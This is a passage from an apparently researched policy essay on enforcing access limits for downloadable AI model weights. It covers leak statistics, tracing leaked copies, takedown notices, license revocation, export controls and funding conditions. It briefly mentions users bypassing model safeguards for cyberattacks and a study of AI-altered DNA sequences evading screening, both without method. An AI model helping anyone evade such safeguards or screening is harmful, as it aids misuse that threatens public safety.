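In 2019, Microsoft and Duke University each withdrew a dataset that had drawn criticism because the people in it had not agreed to appear. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M contained about 10 million photographs of some 100,000 people, and Duke's DukeMTMC contained surveillance videos from the university's campus.

In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited at least one of three face datasets, two of which had been withdrawn. They found that copies and modified versions of the withdrawn datasets remained available, and that researchers kept publishing work based on them.

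Using an old copy did not necessarily break a contract, since taking down a download page does not require recipients to delete their files. The case is therefore weak evidence of how often academics leak data. It is better evidence that withdrawing data has little effect once copies are circulating, even among researchers who publish under their own names and depend on their reputations.

### How often license terms disappear

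A recipient can also lose control of a model by passing it on legally but leaving out the license conditions. This matters for licenses with a flow-down clause, such as AlphaGenome's.

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) followed licenses from AI models to the software that uses them. They took 9,112 popular models from Hugging Face, searched GitHub for Python programs that mentioned them, and analyzed the code to confirm that each program ran the model. They then compared the model's license with the software project's license.

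Under the study's rules, 128,568 (35.5%) of the 362,424 links between a model and a project broke the model's license. Only 0.4% of projects kept the terms of licenses written specifically for machine learning, which often restrict how people may use a model. For non-commercial licenses, the figure was 6.7%. Most of the other projects had a permissive license that allows almost any use.

The 35.5% figure depends heavily on the rules used to interpret the licenses. When Jewitt and colleagues applied two older sets of rules to the same stage, they found violation rates of only 1.1% and 3.2%. Those rules were designed for ordinary software and do not cover the special terms in AI licenses, so they probably miss real violations.

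But the new rules may overcount conflicts, because a project's license normally covers the programmer's own code. If a short program fetches a model from the developer's official page, the programmer hasn't redistributed the weights, and the user may still have to accept the developer's terms there. Jewitt and colleagues also found that choosing a different project license would fix 86.4% of the conflicts, which suggests that many programmers picked a familiar license without thinking about the model.

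License changes between a model and its modified versions are closer to the problem a gated license faces, because people who publish a modified model often distribute its weights. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) compared the licenses of models on Hugging Face with those of the models they came from, and found that the newer model's license was often less restrictive. The study ranked licenses by the direction of these changes, and the ranking accounted for 84% of them. Seven of the first eight licenses in the ranking, which people tended to move away from, were Google's Gemma licenses, Meta's Llama licenses, or other licenses that restrict use.

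Many people now get weights from someone other than the original developer. Longpre and colleagues found that one group, lmstudio-community, accounted for 16.4% of Hugging Face downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, more than any other publisher. Groups like this convert other developers' models into more convenient formats. They may preserve the license terms, but each transfer is another chance to lose them. If each holder has an 80% chance of passing the terms on correctly, the chance that all three transfers in a chain preserve them is about 51%.

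### Which figures fit a dangerous biological model

Suppose a laboratory wants to share a small biological model that could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. The laboratory plans to approve a few dozen research groups and forbid them from passing on the weights.

This model would probably take longer to leak than LLaMA and Stable Diffusion did, because few hobbyists would want it. Their leak times also cover only public leaks, which are the developer's main worry with a chatbot. If a model could help make a weapon, one private copy in the wrong hands may be worse than a thousand public downloads by curious people, and it is much less likely to be discovered. Two years without a known leak of AlphaFold 3 are therefore very weak evidence that this risk is low.

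The license-drift percentages do not apply here either. They describe public models, used mostly by unscreened programmers. A ban on sharing also means that no later holder could legitimately receive a copy and then forget the terms. The percentages would matter if the laboratory instead allowed sharing under a flow-down clause.

The UK Biobank and NIH records fit better because they involve vetted biomedical researchers working under similar agreements. Borrowed logins and files left over from finished projects would be problems for a gated model too. Accidental uploads might be rarer, since GitHub blocks ordinary files over 100 MB and the AlphaFold 3 weights take up about 1 GB. But a single small file can contain the whole model, while a thief may get only part of a health database.

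The next table applies the rates from those records to the laboratory's model. Its last column gives the largest number of recipients that keeps the chance of a leak at or below 5%.

| Basis for p | p | Leak chance, 50 recipients | Leak chance, 1,000 recipients | Most recipients for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known NIH exposures per request | 1 in 14,100 | 0.4% | 7% | 723 |
| Known NIH exposures per investigator | 1 in 2,200 | 2% | 37% | 112 |
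| Known UK Biobank sales per project | 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 63% | 51 |
| NIH exposures per investigator, if NIH caught one in ten | 1 in 220 | 20% | 99% | 11 |

The estimates of p differ by a factor of more than 60, and they cover different periods and kinds of breach. The rate per request is the least suitable because the laboratory will approve people or groups, not a series of requests from the same person. For a dangerous model, the last two rows are a more prudent starting point and would limit the release to between 11 and 51 groups. The laboratory would also have to count everyone at those groups who can open the file, so it may be better to send even fewer copies and give everyone else hosted access.

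## Finding a breach and acting on it

A developer that suspects a leak can take seven steps. Nobody has published the cost of pursuing leaked weights, so the figures in this table are rough estimates for a US developer, based on ordinary software disputes.

| Step | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the copy | Hours for a famous model; possibly never for a private leak | Nothing for a tip; thousands of dollars a year for a monitoring company |
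| Confirm it | Minutes for an exact copy, days for an altered one | Staff time |
| Preserve evidence | One or two days | Staff time, or about $5,000 with an outside expert |
| Ask the host to remove it | A few days at a cooperative site | Up to about $1,000 per notice |
| Revoke the recipient's license | A day to send the letter, weeks to get an answer | $500 to $3,000 for a lawyer |
| Complain to the institution | Weeks or months | Mostly staff time |
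| Sue | Weeks for an emergency order, one to three years for a judgment | Tens of thousands of dollars for the order; several hundred thousand to over $1 million through trial |

The first six steps might cost about $10,000 in outside fees, which even a small laboratory could afford, but very few could afford the seventh.

### Noticing and confirming the copy

Developers often learn of a leak from someone else. UK Biobank paid a monitoring company and still depended on an anonymous tip. A developer should therefore publish an address for reporting leaks and promise to keep informants' names confidential, which costs almost nothing.

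The quickest way to confirm an exact copy is to compare hashes. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file, and changing a single bit of the file produces a different hash. If each recipient's copy is marked differently, each has a different hash, so a developer that recorded the hashes before sending the files can identify the recipient in minutes.

Hashes no longer match after someone converts the file or trains the model further. The developer can then compare the weights themselves, using a measure called cosine similarity:

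cos(W*, W) = Σ W*ⱼWⱼ / (√Σ W*ⱼ² · √Σ Wⱼ²)

W* is the suspect model and W is the original. The similarity is 1 for identical weights. For two unrelated sets of a million random weights centered on zero, it is typically within about 0.001 of zero. If further training moved the weights in a random direction by 10% of their overall size, the similarity would still be 1/√1.01, or 0.995. Training a separate model from a different random start does not produce a similarity that high.

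Sometimes the developer can see only how the suspect model behaves. In 2024, a team that included Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model that interprets images. The Chinese developers of a similar model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, found that Llama3-V could read the writing on ancient bamboo strips at Tsinghua University and made the same mistakes as their own model. They had trained their model on unpublished scans of the strips. The students apologized and withdrew Llama3-V within days.

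A license may allow a confirmed copy, so GitHub tells copyright owners to check their own licenses before complaining. That check would be quick for AlphaFold 3 but harder for AlphaGenome, whose terms may permit public posting.

### Preserving the evidence

The developer should save its evidence before asking anyone to remove the file, because the page will probably disappear too. The evidence should include the file's hash, the uploader's account name, the date, the license shown on the page and any download count. US federal courts can accept a digital copy without live testimony about its authenticity if a qualified person certifies that its hash matches the original's.

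To win a contract claim, the developer has to show from its own records which version of the terms the recipient accepted, and when. It should also immediately ask the host in writing to preserve login and upload records, since many sites delete these routinely.

Investigators need to take extra care with torrents, because a torrent program normally uploads pieces of a file while it downloads the rest. An investigator who joined a torrent to collect evidence could end up distributing the weights, and a defendant would bring that up in court.

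### How a takedown notice works

Under the DMCA, a website isn't liable for copyright infringement by its users if it follows certain rules, which include removing material promptly after a valid notice. GitHub points out that a single infringement claim can carry damages of up to $150,000. A host therefore has a strong reason to comply with a notice and little reason to investigate who owns the copyright. GitHub checks that a notice meets the legal requirements and leaves the two sides to resolve the dispute itself.

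A developer with a doubtful copyright in its weights can still use a takedown notice to get a file removed within days, because nobody has to rule on the copyright first. But GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* warns that facts, including data, generally have no copyright, and that the process covers only copyrighted material. A sender who knowingly misrepresents that something is infringing can owe the user damages and legal fees. A developer that honestly believes it holds copyright in the weights runs little risk, since no court has settled the question, but one whose lawyers have told it that it has no copyright should not send the notice.

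That developer could instead ask the host to enforce its own rules. The developer would struggle to threaten a US host with a trade secret suit, because Section 230, a 1996 law, shields websites from most claims over what their users post. Section 230 doesn't block intellectual property claims, but Congress specified that the federal trade secret statute isn't an intellectual property law for this purpose.

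If the notice covers a whole GitHub repository (a project's folder of files), GitHub disables the repository without giving the user time to make changes. If it covers only particular files, the user gets about one business day to remove them.

#### Meta's notice of March 2023

Meta (2023) sent GitHub its notice about LLaMA on March 20, 17 days after the torrent spread. OpSec Online, a company that polices copyrights and brands, wrote it on Meta's behalf. The notice named one repository, owned by Shawn Presser, the researcher who had made the leaked models faster to download.

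Presser's repository almost certainly held only his altered version of Meta's download script. He kept the weights on a separate storage service, and they were far too large for an ordinary GitHub repository. In its notice, Meta accused the site of "hosting and/or facilitating the downloading" of LLaMA, which applies whether the repository held the weights or only the script. Meta didn't specify in the notice whether it was claiming copyright in the weights, the code or both.

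Meta had a good claim to have written the original script, but it had released the code under an open-source license, so Presser could argue that he was allowed to change and share it. If Meta's real complaint was that the script helped people copy the weights, Meta needed a copyright in the weights.

GitHub applied the notice to Presser's repository and 402 forks, which are copies that other users make in their own accounts. GitHub doesn't normally disable forks unless the copyright owner lists them. For a network of more than 100 repositories, however, it may disable all of them if the owner states that it has reviewed a representative number and believes that all or most infringe to the same extent. Meta's notice included that statement, in the wording GitHub prescribes, so GitHub may have removed some copies of the script that nobody at Meta or OpSec had looked at.

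GitHub published the notice the next day. By then, Stanford had released Alpaca, and people were running LLaMA on laptops. The notice made one convenient route to the weights harder to find but didn't affect the torrent.

#### The counter-notice

A user who thinks a takedown was a mistake can send a counter-notice. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* requires the user's name, address and telephone number, and a statement under penalty of perjury that they believe in good faith the removal was an error. The user must also agree to the jurisdiction of a US federal court, in Northern California if they live abroad. GitHub then restores the material after 10 to 14 days (business days under the statute) unless the owner shows that it has sued.

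Someone who leaked a file anonymously would have to reveal their identity to contest a takedown, so many takedowns will go unanswered. If the user does respond, the developer gets a named defendant and an agreed court, but has only two or three weeks to sue.

That deadline creates problems for weights. The suit has to seek an order against infringement, so a contract claim alone may not keep the file down. The owner of an American work generally has to apply for copyright registration and get a decision before suing for infringement. An ordinary application can take months, while the Copyright Office's $800 faster service usually takes about a week. The office might refuse to register weights, though, because no human chose the numbers. The developer could still sue after a refusal, but it would begin the case with an official opinion against it. A developer that plans to rely on takedown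 notices should therefore apply before it releases the model.

After Meta's notice, a draft counter-notice dated March 31, 2023 appeared online. Someone had asked an AI model to write it, and it still had blanks for the sender's name and address. It made serious arguments that LLaMA's weights had no copyright because they were functional, came from mathematical processes and were based on facts. It also claimed that most of LLaMA's training data was in the public domain, which confuses publicly available text with text that is not under copyright.

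The affected user filed a counter-notice, according to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, which summarizes a Business Insider report. The user argued that the material did not qualify for copyright protection, which was also the draft's argument, but it is unclear whether the user took any wording from the draft. GitHub restored the repository, and Meta does not appear to have taken the matter further.

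GitHub has to restore the material whenever the owner doesn't sue by the deadline, so its decision doesn't mean that the user was right about copyright. Owners with much stronger copyrights also let the deadline pass. Take-Two, the publisher of the Grand Theft Auto games, got a fan project removed in December 2025 by alleging that it contained leaked source code. The project's developers denied this in a counter-notice on December 22, and GitHub restored their work when Take-Two did not sue, as TorrentFreak's *GitHub Restores Repo of GTA Mod ‘Multi Theft Auto’* reports. By not suing, Meta avoided the risk of a ruling that it had no copyright in any of its models.

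#### UK Biobank's notices

UK Biobank has used the same procedure far more often. According to *UK Biobank health data keeps ending up on GitHub*, a privacy researcher who posts as Cynddl had counted 110 of its notices to GitHub by April 2026, targeting 197 repositories belonging to 170 developers. Many of the notices named particular files. Participants' health records are mostly facts, so UK Biobank's copyright in them could be at least as doubtful as a developer's copyright in weights.

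UK Biobank sends a legal notice only after it has failed to identify or reach the researcher, according to the privacy campaign group medConfidential. The group concludes in *The latest (March 2026) Biobank mess (and consequences for everyone else)* (2026) that UK Biobank doesn't know who its users are. That goes too far, because UK Biobank could have a complete list of approved researchers and still be unable to match a pseudonym on GitHub to one of them. Developers of gated models could reduce this problem by asking applicants for their usernames on the main code- and model-sharing sites.

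### Meta's notice of May 2026

In May 2026, a company acting for Meta emailed a legal notice to the Heretic Free Software Project, which distributed modified versions of Meta's Llama models. The project removed the modified models from every repository it controlled, according to AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* summarizes the statement the project posted on Reddit under the name "p-e-w, Chief Heretic." The statement announced that the project was "recanting" the models, a word probably meant as mockery, and called the way Meta had created Llama legally and ethically questionable.

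Neither account gives the legal basis for Meta's demand. The *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* gives users ownership of the changes they make, subject to Meta's ownership of the original, so at least under those terms, Meta couldn't simply claim to own the modifications. Meta could have argued that the files still contained its own material, or that the project had broken a condition of the license. The agreement also lets Meta end the license of anyone who breaches it, and that person must then stop using the model and delete it.

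The notice worked quickly because the project had public accounts to lose and could be reached by email. It probably also made the project harder to reach next time, since the project set up a mirror of its code in Germany, planned more, and said it was working on ways to keep its models available without depending on any one provider. Meta's letter did not affect copies that other people had already downloaded.

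### Revoking the license and going to the institution

Revoking a license takes away permission to use the weights, but the recipient still has the file. If the developer holds copyright in the weights, further copying may be infringement. If it doesn't, the developer can rely only on the recipient's promise to stop using the weights and delete them. LLaMA's license contained no promise to delete, so Meta could not have used it to demand the file back from a leaker.

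The developer should suspend the recipient's access before revoking it, because someone may have stolen the recipient's password. Suspension stops new downloads while the recipient explains what happened, and the developer can undo it if the explanation is convincing.

It is also a mistake to demand immediate deletion of everything, because the recipient's files and logs may be the only evidence of who leaked the weights. A better letter would tell the recipient to:

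- stop using and sharing the weights
- list everyone who has had access to them
- give one copy, with the access logs, to the university's lawyers
- delete the remaining copies and confirm this in writing

California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers of generative AI to build hidden disclosures into content their systems create, and to make licensees keep that feature. If a provider learns that a licensee has disabled it, the provider must revoke the license within 96 hours, as Henderson and Lemley note. The rule wouldn't cover a protein model with a few hundred academic users, but four days is a reasonable target for any developer. A developer could meet it only by deciding in advance who can approve a revocation.

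Unlike the developer, the university can search university computers, interview staff, suspend accounts and discipline people. The developer should write to the office that signed the license, copy the research office and the head of information security, and include the hash, the download record and a deadline for a reply.

The complaint may still move slowly. US federal rules define research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, so leaking a file doesn't automatically lead to a misconduct inquiry. The university would more likely treat it as a breach of contract or of its computer-use policy. Privacy law generally prevents an American university from revealing how it disciplined a student, so the developer might never learn the outcome. The developer can still ask the university to confirm that the copies are gone and that the person no longer has access.

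The developer's strongest leverage is the university's wish to keep using its models. The developer could refuse to send new weights to the laboratory, or to the whole university, until it gets a proper answer. It should rarely punish the whole university, because hundreds of people who did nothing wrong could lose access.

### Breaches that nobody took to court

The best-known reported breach of a Llama license became public in 2024. Reuters reported that researchers, some of them at a research institute of China's People's Liberation Army, had described a chatbot for military intelligence built on an early Llama model. Meta, whose terms prohibited military use, called the use unauthorized and contrary to its policy, but is not known to have sued.

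*Beyond the Binary* judges license terms by an extreme case, the use of Meta's weights by Chinese military researchers. Meta would have had to show that the researchers accepted its terms, even though they could have gotten the weights from someone else. It would then have had to overcome the immunity that foreign governments usually have in US courts, and persuade China to enforce the judgment against its own army. Enforcing a signed license against a university in Ohio would be much easier.

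Image models are a better test of whether developers want to sue. Henderson and Lemley observe that the terms of open models such as Stable Diffusion almost universally prohibit making sexual images of people without their consent. Many people have used the models for that, and some run businesses that a developer could find. Yet Henderson and Lemley found no case brought by a developer. In 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of several websites that generate such images, but on behalf of the public rather than to enforce the models' licenses.

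Publicity has settled some disputes without a lawsuit. Llama3-V's developers withdrew their model because their reputation was at stake. Mistral responded more mildly when its model leaked. Its chief executive commented on the page hosting the file, suggesting that the uploader consider crediting Mistral. The model was already old, so Mistral probably lost little by leaving it online.

Publicity works best against people who care what other researchers think of them and whose model is already public. It would be a poor response to a private leak of a dangerous biological model, since an announcement could prompt people to look for the file. The developer would do better to quietly contact the people known to have it and, if the model could help someone cause serious harm, tell the authorities.

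### The litigation record

Henderson and Lemley note that some developers have suspended accounts on services they run themselves. As of December 2026, no developer appears to have sued publicly over a weights license, though some disputes may have been settled or arbitrated privately. The closest case is the Beijing ruling over Douyin's cartoon filter, but the defendant, Yiruike, had never accepted a license from Douyin.

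One explanation for the lack of lawsuits is cost. Henderson and Lemley don't find it sufficient, since the developers include some of the largest companies in the world, and lawyers might take the most harmful cases for free. They think it matters more that the legal claims are doubtful and that a lawsuit could set a precedent for other websites to use against the companies. They suggest that this second risk is why Google has not sued the AI companies that reportedly copied YouTube videos in breach of its terms.

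That reasoning applies less to a university laboratory that trained a protein model on public scientific databases. The laboratory hasn't copied anyone's website, so it has less to fear from a strong ruling on contracts and would make a more sympathetic plaintiff, but it can't afford to sue.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against breaking into computers, offers a developer little help when an approved recipient leaks the weights. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't violate the act merely by misusing information they were allowed to access. A request gate does give the developer a possible claim against someone who downloads the weights with a professor's stolen password, which it wouldn't have over a public download.

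The DMCA also forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Henderson and Lemley think this rule is unlikely to apply to openly available weights, because nobody has to bypass anything to get them. A gated download does have a lock, but the rule protects only copyrighted works, so the claim still depends on whether the developer holds a copyright in the weights. Such a claim also wouldn't make a takedown faster. GitHub has lawyers and engineers review each claim, and leaves the material up if they can't tell whether the claim is valid.

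The lack of lawsuits leaves the enforceability of these licenses untested. A developer that had a signed agreement and a marked copy, and that responded quickly, would have a much stronger case than Meta had in 2023. The table shows what that developer could expect from each of the people it might pursue.

| Target | Legal ground | Main obstacle | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leaker | Breach of contract; trade secret law if the license required secrecy | Proving who used the account; the leaker may have little money | Loss of access and perhaps discipline at work; a court order if the evidence is strong; little compensation |
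| The hosting site | Takedown notice; the site's own rules | Doubtful copyright; a counter-notice; foreign sites that ignore US notices | Removal within days from major sites, sometimes only for a few weeks |
| File-sharing users | Copyright, if it exists; trade secret law if they knew of the breach while the weights were still secret | There may be thousands of them, visible only as internet addresses, and none need have accepted the license | No lawsuit, and the file keeps circulating |
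| Downstream users, such as a company with a product built on the weights | Contract if they accepted the terms; otherwise copyright or trade secret law; unfair competition in China | Proving that the product uses the weights and that the user knew of the breach | An established company probably withdraws the product or negotiates; hobbyists and foreign armed forces carry on |

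## Backing a license with public law and funding conditions

A developer that wants to enforce a license has to find the leaker, pay its own lawyers and rely on rights that no court has tested for weights. Public law could help with all of this. Congress could forbid people to share certain kinds of models, whether or not anyone holds a copyright in them. A government agency could investigate breaches at public expense. A statute would also bind people who have never seen the license, such as a stranger who downloads a leaked copy.

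A federal rule also avoids copyright preemption, which overrides only state law. In New York, preemption might make a contractual promise not to share the weights unenforceable, but it wouldn't affect the same ban in a federal regulation.

Penalties under US export law can be much stronger than the private remedies for breaking a license. Someone who willfully violates export law can go to prison for up to 20 years, and even an accidental violation can lead to a civil fine of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The government doesn't have to prove that anyone owned the file or lost money. However, few rules cover model weights, and the government can't impose penalties without one that does.

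### Whether a gated file counts as published

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover software and technology as well as physical goods. Emailing a file abroad can be an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export." A professor in Boston who gives a controlled model to a Canadian student in the same lab could therefore be exporting it to Canada.

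Published technology and software are exempt. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, they count as published once they are available to the public without restrictions on their further dissemination.

ESMC 6B easily meets this test because anyone may download it and pass it on under the MIT license. The AlphaFold 3 weights almost certainly don't, because recipients can't share them outside their organization. AlphaGenome is a closer case. Anyone can request it, but recipients may pass it on only for non-commercial use and with Google's terms attached, so it probably fails too. The number of people who already have the weights doesn't alone determine whether a model meets the test.

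An academic release might have qualified as published under the pre-2016 wording. That text, preserved in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Sec. 734.7 Published information and software*, included material available free or at cost to "a community of persons interested in the subject matter," such as scientists in one field. Universities should check that their guidance doesn't still rely on that version.

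Two other exemptions help researchers, but neither fits permanently gated weights well. One covers material sent to journal reviewers or other researchers, if the sender intends to make it public once a journal accepts it. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* lists the other, which covers the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. A laboratory that gates its weights may publish the paper and the predictions, but it doesn't intend to publish the weights.

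A developer that fails the test can usually still send the file abroad without the government's permission, because most items that aren't on the control list can go to most countries without it. The developer must still avoid embargoed countries, organizations on the Entity List, and certain military or weapons uses. A developer that posts the same weights for everyone, with no restrictions, generally doesn't have these duties.

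### Controls on weights in December 2026

The United States briefly had an export rule for model weights, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It required an export license for the weights of the most advanced closed models. The threshold was 10^26 training operations, about a hundred times the figure Biohub gives for the largest ESM3. Thompson Hine (2025), a law firm, reported that the rule exempted all open-weight models, as well as any closed model less powerful than the best open one. The rule would not have covered any of the biological models discussed so far.

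| Date | What the US government did |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Commerce issued the AI Diffusion Rule |
| May 2025 | Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it |
| June 12, 2026 | Commerce required Anthropic to get an export license before giving any foreign person access to two models |
| June 26, 2026 | Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for one of the models |
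| June 30, 2026 | Commerce lifted the controls on both models |
| November 19, 2026 | A new rule on chips and remote computing took effect, and Commerce formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule |

According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect a year after Commerce announced its rescission in May 2025, because Commerce had not taken the steps needed to rescind it. Many people treated the rule as no longer in force after the announcement. The law firm Pillsbury warned exporters that the government has five years to bring a case, so a company that relied on the announcement was taking a risk.

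Commerce has completed the repeal, according to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) and Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026). The replacement deals mainly with chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes new license requirements for data centers that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, and for advanced chips going to five more countries. The repeal probably also removed the old rule's special control on weights, but a developer with a model near the old threshold should check the current control list.

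#### The letters to Anthropic

Commerce can act against a model without any such entry on the list, as it did in June 2026 when it sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter. Such a letter tells one company that it now needs an export license for a particular item, and BIS can send one without publishing a rule or asking for public comment. This one covered Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and applied to every foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

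The government worried that users could bypass the models' safeguards and use the models for cyberattacks. It lifted the controls less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organizations.

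The main legal doubt was whether hosted access counted as an export. Anthropic's users sent text to its computers and got text back, but never received the weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which using software remotely is not an export. An Anthropic customer sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

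A downloadable model would give Commerce a stronger case. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* agrees that giving someone the weights probably releases technology to them. Still, the EAR defines "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown notes that Commerce never identified that item for Anthropic's models. Commerce might more easily identify one for a dangerous biological model, because its control list already includes certain pathogens and the technology for producing them.

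If Commerce sent such a letter to a laboratory that had already given its weights to 50 research groups, the laboratory would have to stop sending copies abroad. The letter would not bind the 50 groups until Commerce notified them too. Commerce could identify them from the laboratory's list of recipients, which is one practical advantage a gate offers the government.

Commerce's actions against Anthropic also changed how other companies release models. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government's "voluntary framework" for reviewing new models is voluntary in name only, since companies have seen what happened to Anthropic. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) observed in October that the administration had still not published the framework, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered. The framework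 reportedly applies to highly capable general-purpose models, and Tech Policy Press reports that it excludes open-weight ones. It is therefore unlikely to cover a university's protein model.

### Grant conditions

Universities depend on public research money, so a funder can put pressure on them without going to court. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) already does this with the genetic data in dbGaP:

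1. A researcher applies for a particular dataset, and an official with authority to sign for the university joins the application.
2. An NIH committee checks that the proposed research fits the conditions attached to the data.
3. The researcher and the university agree not to share the data with anyone outside the approved project, to protect it, and to report any breach within 24 hours.
4. When the project ends, they must delete the data.
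5. If they break the rules, NIH can suspend their access. If the rules are also a condition of a grant, it can withhold payments, end the grant or refuse new ones.

NIH could apply most of this to weights. It might require any laboratory it funds to follow the sharing and security terms of a gated model, and to report any loss of the weights to both NIH and the developer. NIH could enforce those terms without showing that the developer owned the weights or had lost a sale. A state university's immunity from private lawsuits wouldn't protect it from NIH, which could stop paying instead of suing.

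In 2025, NIH extended its data rules to limit the sharing of generative AI models trained on its controlled-access human genetic data, because a model can reveal parts of its training data. Carter and Butchello note that experts have recommended managed access for such models. These limits protect the people whose data was used in training, but they wouldn't help a developer whose model was trained on public protein structures.

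Under the False Claims Act, a university that gets federal money by misrepresenting its compliance with the funding terms can owe three times the government's loss. In 2024, Pennsylvania State University paid $1.25 million to settle allegations that it had not met the cybersecurity requirements in its contracts with the Defense Department and NASA. A former chief information officer at one of its laboratories brought the case and received $250,000 of the settlement. Such rewards, which no existing weights license offers, give insiders a reason to report poor security before a leak happens.

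Enforcing grant conditions still depends on someone noticing the breach. NIH relies heavily on researchers to report their own violations. The conditions also don't apply to companies, hobbyists or foreign universities that take no US funding.

It is also unclear why taxpayers should enforce a company's commercial terms. If a professor uses AlphaFold 3 to help a drug company, Google may lose a customer, but the public might get a useful drug. A funder has a much better reason to protect a model that could help someone make a pathogen. A sensible funding condition would therefore apply only to models that the funder, or an independent panel, has judged dangerous.

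#### Dual-use research policy

Dual-use research is legitimate work that someone could also use to cause harm. The US policy on dual-use research issued in May 2024 requires institutions to review certain experiments on dangerous pathogens and toxins, and a university that doesn't comply can lose federal funding. The policy encourages, but does not require, institutions to oversee computational models that could help design dangerous agents.

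An executive order of May 2025 told the White House science office to revise or replace that policy. It also ordered tougher grant terms, which create a kind of pressure that gated licenses lack. Under these terms, a violation by one researcher can count as a violation by the university, which can lose its current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science grants for up to five years.

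But the order's definition of dangerous research covers work that makes infectious agents or toxins more harmful or transmissible. Leaking a protein model's weights doesn't fit that definition, even if someone could later use them in such work. A university would face these penalties for a leak only if the policy or the grant terms explicitly covered model weights. Before relying on either, a developer should check the version that applies to the grant.

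### California's 96-hour rule

Unlike most public rules, California's AI Transparency Act relies on the developer's license. The act covers generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users and requires hidden disclosures in the images, video and audio they produce. If a licensee disables these disclosures, the developer must revoke the license within 96 hours.

A provider that sends a revocation letter on time has done what the act requires, even if the licensee has downloaded the weights and keeps running them. The act therefore depends on the license being enforceable. A provider with no copyright in the weights would have to sue for breach of contract and would again face the preemption and damages problems.

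Under the act, as Henderson and Lemley quote it, a licensee "shall cease using" the system after revocation. That duty comes from the statute and doesn't depend on who owns the weights. Government lawyers, including the state attorney general, can ask a court to enforce it. But it applies to licensees, and someone who found the model on a file-sharing network may never have been one.

The 96-hour deadline also starts only when the provider knows about the change, so a provider that doesn't look for violations will rarely have to revoke a license. Some providers may prefer not to know, because they face a fine of $5,000 for each violation, with each day counting separately.

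In 2025, California's legislature postponed the act's start from January to August 2026 and added a rule for hosting platforms, due to begin in January 2027. Under that rule, sites that offer the code or weights of generative AI systems for download must not knowingly offer systems that lack the required disclosures. For open models, this will probably work better than revoking licenses, because a platform can remove a file without suing anyone, whatever the license says.

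### Who should enforce the limits

Henderson and Lemley want legislatures, not companies, to decide which uses of AI to forbid. They worry that private terms discourage good-faith research, restrict competition and give companies something close to a copyright in material that copyright law does not protect. They acknowledge that their approach would leave developers with even fewer tools against misuse.

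Policymakers have sometimes assumed that licenses already control the risks of open models. When a US agency asked about those risks in 2024, Meta pointed to the uses forbidden by its Llama 2 terms. The agency's report then suggested that the government could review and approve a model's license before the developer releases the weights. Reviewers might catch a badly drafted sharing clause, but their approval wouldn't give the developer a copyright or identify who had leaked the file.

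A law against harmful uses would suit some gated models better than others. Making a biological weapon is already a serious crime, so a useful new law would act earlier, for example by forbidding people to share the weights of listed high-risk models without approval. Legislatures have little reason to criminalize breaking a non-commercial limit on an ordinary protein model, because that limit is a business decision.

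Carter and Butchello rely more on incentives. They recommend that funders offer free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly, pay for new platforms where needed, and support tools and workshops to help people run them. A small laboratory would then have a reason to host its model instead of sending out copies, which would leave far fewer copies to police. They ask the platforms to apply transparent, consistent criteria and to make models easy to find and compare.

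Journals could also help by accepting tiered access to a paper's data and tools, which would remove one of the main reasons scientists have for posting everything. Carter and Butchello describe how Microsoft worked with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science to set up this kind of access for some of the data and tools behind a paper in *Science*. The study had tested whether AI-altered sequences could get past the screening that DNA companies use, so publishing everything could have helped people evade that screening.

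Know Your Scientist, which proposes that universities vouch for their researchers, favors voluntary adoption first. Developers could start at once and learn which checks work before a legislature makes them compulsory. But careless developers and universities are the least likely to volunteer. Funding conditions might be a good second step, since an agency can change them more easily than Congress can change a statute.

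Several critics of the Anthropic episode want Congress to act sooner. Rozenshtein argues that if the government is going to switch models on and off, it needs meaningful standards and a defined process. The Center for American Progress would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Those protections would also matter to a small laboratory, which couldn't afford a long fight over a secret letter.

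### Cost, foreign researchers and open science

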